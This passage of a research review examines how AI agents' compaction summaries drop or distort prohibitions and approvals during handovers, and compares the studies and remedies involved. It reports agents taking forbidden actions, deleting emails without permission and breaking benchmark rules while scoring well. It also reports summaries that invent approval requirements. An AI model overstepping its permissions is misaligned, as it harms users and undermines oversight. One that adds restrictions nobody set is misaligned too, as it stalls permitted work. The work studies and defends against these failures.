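The stop status seems to matter most for the immediate decision. Restoring every field except the stop status still left forbidden actions in 7% of runs, while leaving out any one of the other three fields led to none. In another comparison, adding only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Adding only the prerequisite left them at 73.4%, so telling the executor which approval was missing hardly helped without also telling it to stop.

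Besides adding four facts, the full repair changed the note's status flags and replaced its recommended action with the safe fallback. An executor that simply followed the recommendation would therefore have looked much improved.

The researchers also left the 64 notes unchanged and told the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the notes still had a weakened blocker. A developer who tested only the final action would conclude that the handover worked. The weakened notes would cause trouble later if another agent read them without that instruction, or if someone saved them as a record of what the reviewer had found.

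Scores on programming tests can hide the same damage. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't just write a wrapper around the original. On average, the first compaction summary had lost about one of the three rules, and the tenth had lost about two. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule usually stays lost. Yet the agents' scores were about the same whether the software compacted early and often or late and rarely. The agents could reread their own code to see what was left to do, and the tests measured only whether the program worked.

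Of the three rules, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of about 0.5 per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. The agents that cheated had started before their first compaction, so forgetting the rules can't explain why they began.

### Summaries that agents write for themselves

Sun's experiment produced its notes under conditions designed to encourage the agent to play down a blocker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, used an ordinary request for a summary, and nobody encouraged the agent to play anything down. Chu looked for the opposite mistake, where a summary includes a permission or restriction that the record contradicts.

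The agents did synthetic office and programming tasks, and a ledger listed which actions were allowed, which were forbidden and which needed somebody's approval. At compaction, each agent wrote a summary for its successor, which saw that and the system prompt but not the user's original request. A rule-based filter flagged suspicious summaries and two AI readers checked them. On fresh tasks, these are the shares of all readable summaries in which both readers confirmed a mistake:

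| Model | Unsupported restriction | Unsupported permission |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The true rates are probably higher. The AI readers saw only summaries that the filter had flagged, and when Chu checked 60 items from an earlier round by hand, he found 12 apparent mistakes that the AI readers hadn't confirmed. The agent also wrote most of the summaries when it was trying to finish, whereas deployed agents summarize when their context fills up. When Chu forced summaries partway through a task, unsupported restrictions rose to 6.4% for Qwen3-8B and 2.7% for gpt-oss-20b.

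Chu tested whether these sentences changed the successor's behavior by restoring the task to the moment of compaction and running the successor again with harmless filler in place of the suspect sentence. In one case, a manager, Ben Mehta, had approved renaming a folder and then withdrawn his approval, but the summary reported that he had approved it with a condition. The successor renamed the folder in two of four runs with that sentence and in none with the filler.

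Over two sets of runs, removing the false permissions cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. Successors that received the full history took no unauthorised actions. But Chu decided to pool those two sets only after seeing the results. In a later set, unauthorised actions fell from 17 to 11 out of 48, which could easily be chance.

The evidence on restrictions is weaker still. In the test Chu planned in advance, successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the filler, a difference that could again be due to chance. A follow-up found a larger drop, from 121 to 106 out of 156, but it loses statistical significance if one of two groups of tasks is left out. Many of these restrictions began when an agent asked for approval to act on the wrong target and the system refused. In the summary, this refusal became a general need for approval.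 Stating the true permission told the successor which target was allowed, which deleting the sentence about approval did not do, and it cut the requests to 43 in the planned test.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The 76.7% and 1.3% figures measure different risks. Sun and colleagues started with notes that should have contained a blocker and counted how many weakened it. Chu started with all summaries and counted how many contained a false statement about what was allowed. A summary that silently drops a real prohibition counts as a failure under Sun's method, but under Chu's it counts only if the summary also claims that the action is permitted.

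Both kinds of failure occur in cases like Ben Mehta's, where losing a withdrawal creates a false permission. Chu traced 18 false permissions to approvals that somebody had withdrawn, and only five of the summaries mentioned the withdrawal. These figures can't show how often withdrawals are lost, because Chu selected the 18 for being wrong.

Two other studies counted losses in ordinary summaries, which helps to separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the pressure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions such as "don't act until I tell you to" in long conversations and agent logs. The summarisers they tested kept only 17% of these instructions on average. Current products probably keep more, since most of those summarisers were fairly small open models and many of the long conversations were shorter ones joined together. The stronger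 GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material.

Salle and colleagues looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, in which users gave 269 instructions that should have survived compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second AI judge. Summaries dropped 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone, but only 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build. The half-built program still shows some of what the user wanted, while nothing about an untouched folder indicates that it should be left alone.

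| Study | Where the notes came from | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ordinary summaries of long conversations and logs | A planted instruction is missing | 83% |
| Sun and colleagues | Notes written under designed pressure | A known blocker is weaker or missing | 51% overall |
| Salle and colleagues | Real programming sessions | A user's instruction is missing | 19%, or 36.8% for things to leave alone |
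| Chu | Agents' summaries for their successors | The summary contains a false permission or restriction | 0.1% to 2.4% |

So most of the gap probably comes from what each study measured. Studies that count losses find rates in the tens of per cent even when the notes weren't designed to fail. That design matters more for the forbidden actions. Sun's executor was told not to stop for caveats, and several notes gave it reasons to proceed, so the 60.8% shows what can happen under those conditions, not how often those conditions arise.

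Results vary widely between models in Sun's study. Blockers weakened in 16.2% of episodes with Qwen3.5-397B and in 70.4% with DeepSeek's V4 Pro without extended reasoning. In a smaller check, the figure for GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning was 2.9%. But differences between models are unlikely to explain why Chu's rates are lower, because the main models in that study were much smaller than most of Sun's and would be expected to make more mistakes. The larger models that Chu tried had similar or lower rates. Nobody has scored the same summaries by both methods, so we can't yet determine more exactly how much each factor contributes to the gap.

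### Warnings or fields

The simplest remedy is to word the prohibition more forcefully. Wang and colleagues tried putting "This is an important constraint" in front of the planted instructions. In logs of agents using tools, one summariser then kept 22% of the instructions, up from 9%, and 38%, up from 24%, with a different summary prompt. Explicitly asking the summariser for constraints that should persist isn't enough either. Salle's summary prompt included this request, and the agents still dropped the three programming rules.

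A reminder after compaction works better. In February 2026, an AI alignment director at Meta reported that her agent had started deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang and colleagues built a similar test, in which an agent could suggest deletions but had to wait for permission. It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell to 13. But a user who has to repeat every prohibition after every compaction will eventually forget one, and many users won't notice when compaction happens.

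The alternative is to keep prohibitions in a separate list that the summariser can't rewrite. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting constraint into a list, and attach the list to every later summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the constraints. On two-choice questions about what to do next, the incoming model obeyed them 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is little better than guessing.

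*The Missing Boundary* (2026) supports the idea that compaction is harmless if the constraints survive it. Five models received either the full history, a summary that kept the original authorisation, scope, forbidden actions and confirmation rules, or a summary without them. The models committed no violations in the first two conditions and substantially more in the third.

Doubts need similar treatment. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) finds that summarising often removes the label "unverified" from a claim, and therefore wants systems to store that status in a field tied to the claim.

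Fields can still omit or misstate information. Wang's list draws only on what the user typed, so it would miss the vendor document's blocker, which came from a reviewer, and Ben Mehta's withdrawal, which came from a tool. Headings, including those in *Handoff Debt*'s structured notes, also do little if the model fills them in wrongly. When Chu tried a summary prompt with a section for approvals, 5.9% of Qwen3-8B's summaries still contained unsupported restrictions, compared with about 7.4% under the default prompt. False permissions also remained, but there were too few to compare.

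A correct field may fail to override a false sentence elsewhere in the note, either. Chu planted a false approval in otherwise clean summaries, and the successors took the tempting action in 53 of 142 runs. Attaching the true permissions but leaving the false sentence in place lowered the count only to 42, while replacing the sentence with filler lowered it to one. Software that keeps a list of prohibitions should therefore also look for text that contradicts the list, and remove it or at least refuse the action. Under CFRC's frozen contract, software already rejects any plan that breaks the contract's terms, and this check doesn't depend on the incoming model relying on the correct text.

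Warnings and fields work best together. In Sun's experiment, a short instruction to check authorisation prevented nearly all the forbidden actions, because it reached the executor at the moment it acted. But the executor needs something reliable to check, which a field can supply. Before starting, the executor could also restate what it must not do, as the incoming doctor restates the case in I-PASS, and software could compare that restatement with the fields.

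All four fields are probably worth storing, even though the stop status alone prevented the forbidden action. An agent given only the stop status can't determine when it may continue or whom to ask. The prerequisite and owner also let the software lift a prohibition once the right person has approved. Otherwise, expired rules would accumulate and the agent would keep asking about settled questions.

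Developers can prevent some false restrictions by writing a clearer system prompt. The prompt in Chu's main tests contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one explaining that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. Unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on fresh tasks, and agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. This works only if the rules and the request name every action that needs approval, so it would be risky in a company with some unwritten rules.

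### Counting the losses in real use

Salle's study of 44 sessions comes closest to showing how common the loss is in practice, but it didn't follow what happened afterwards. Companies that run AI agents could find out, because they can save the full trajectories.

They would sample sessions from several products, with the users' consent, and an outside auditor would choose the sample. For each compaction, human readers would read the full trajectory and list every prohibition, missing approval and stated doubt still in force. Other readers would check whether each one appeared in the summary and was still worded as an instruction to stop, wait or verify. They would also mark any permission or restriction that the trajectory didn't support, so that one study covered both Sun's kind of failure and Chu's.

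The researchers would then track what the successor agent does. Many lost prohibitions never matter because the agent has no reason to do what they forbid, such as opening a particular folder. Where the agent did have a chance to break a lost prohibition, the researchers would rerun that point in an isolated copy of the task with the original summary, with the missing fields restored, and with the full history. If the agent misbehaved equally often in all three conditions, the summary was not the cause.

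This would give three rates to multiply. If summaries lose 20% of prohibitions, 10% of the lost ones later become relevant, and the agent breaks 30% of those because of the loss, then the handover would cause violations of 0.6% of all prohibitions. Estimating a rate that low to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 5,700 prohibitions, and more in practice because prohibitions from the same session tend to survive or disappear together. That is over 20 times as many as Salle and colleagues had, but a widely used programming agent probably receives that many in a day.
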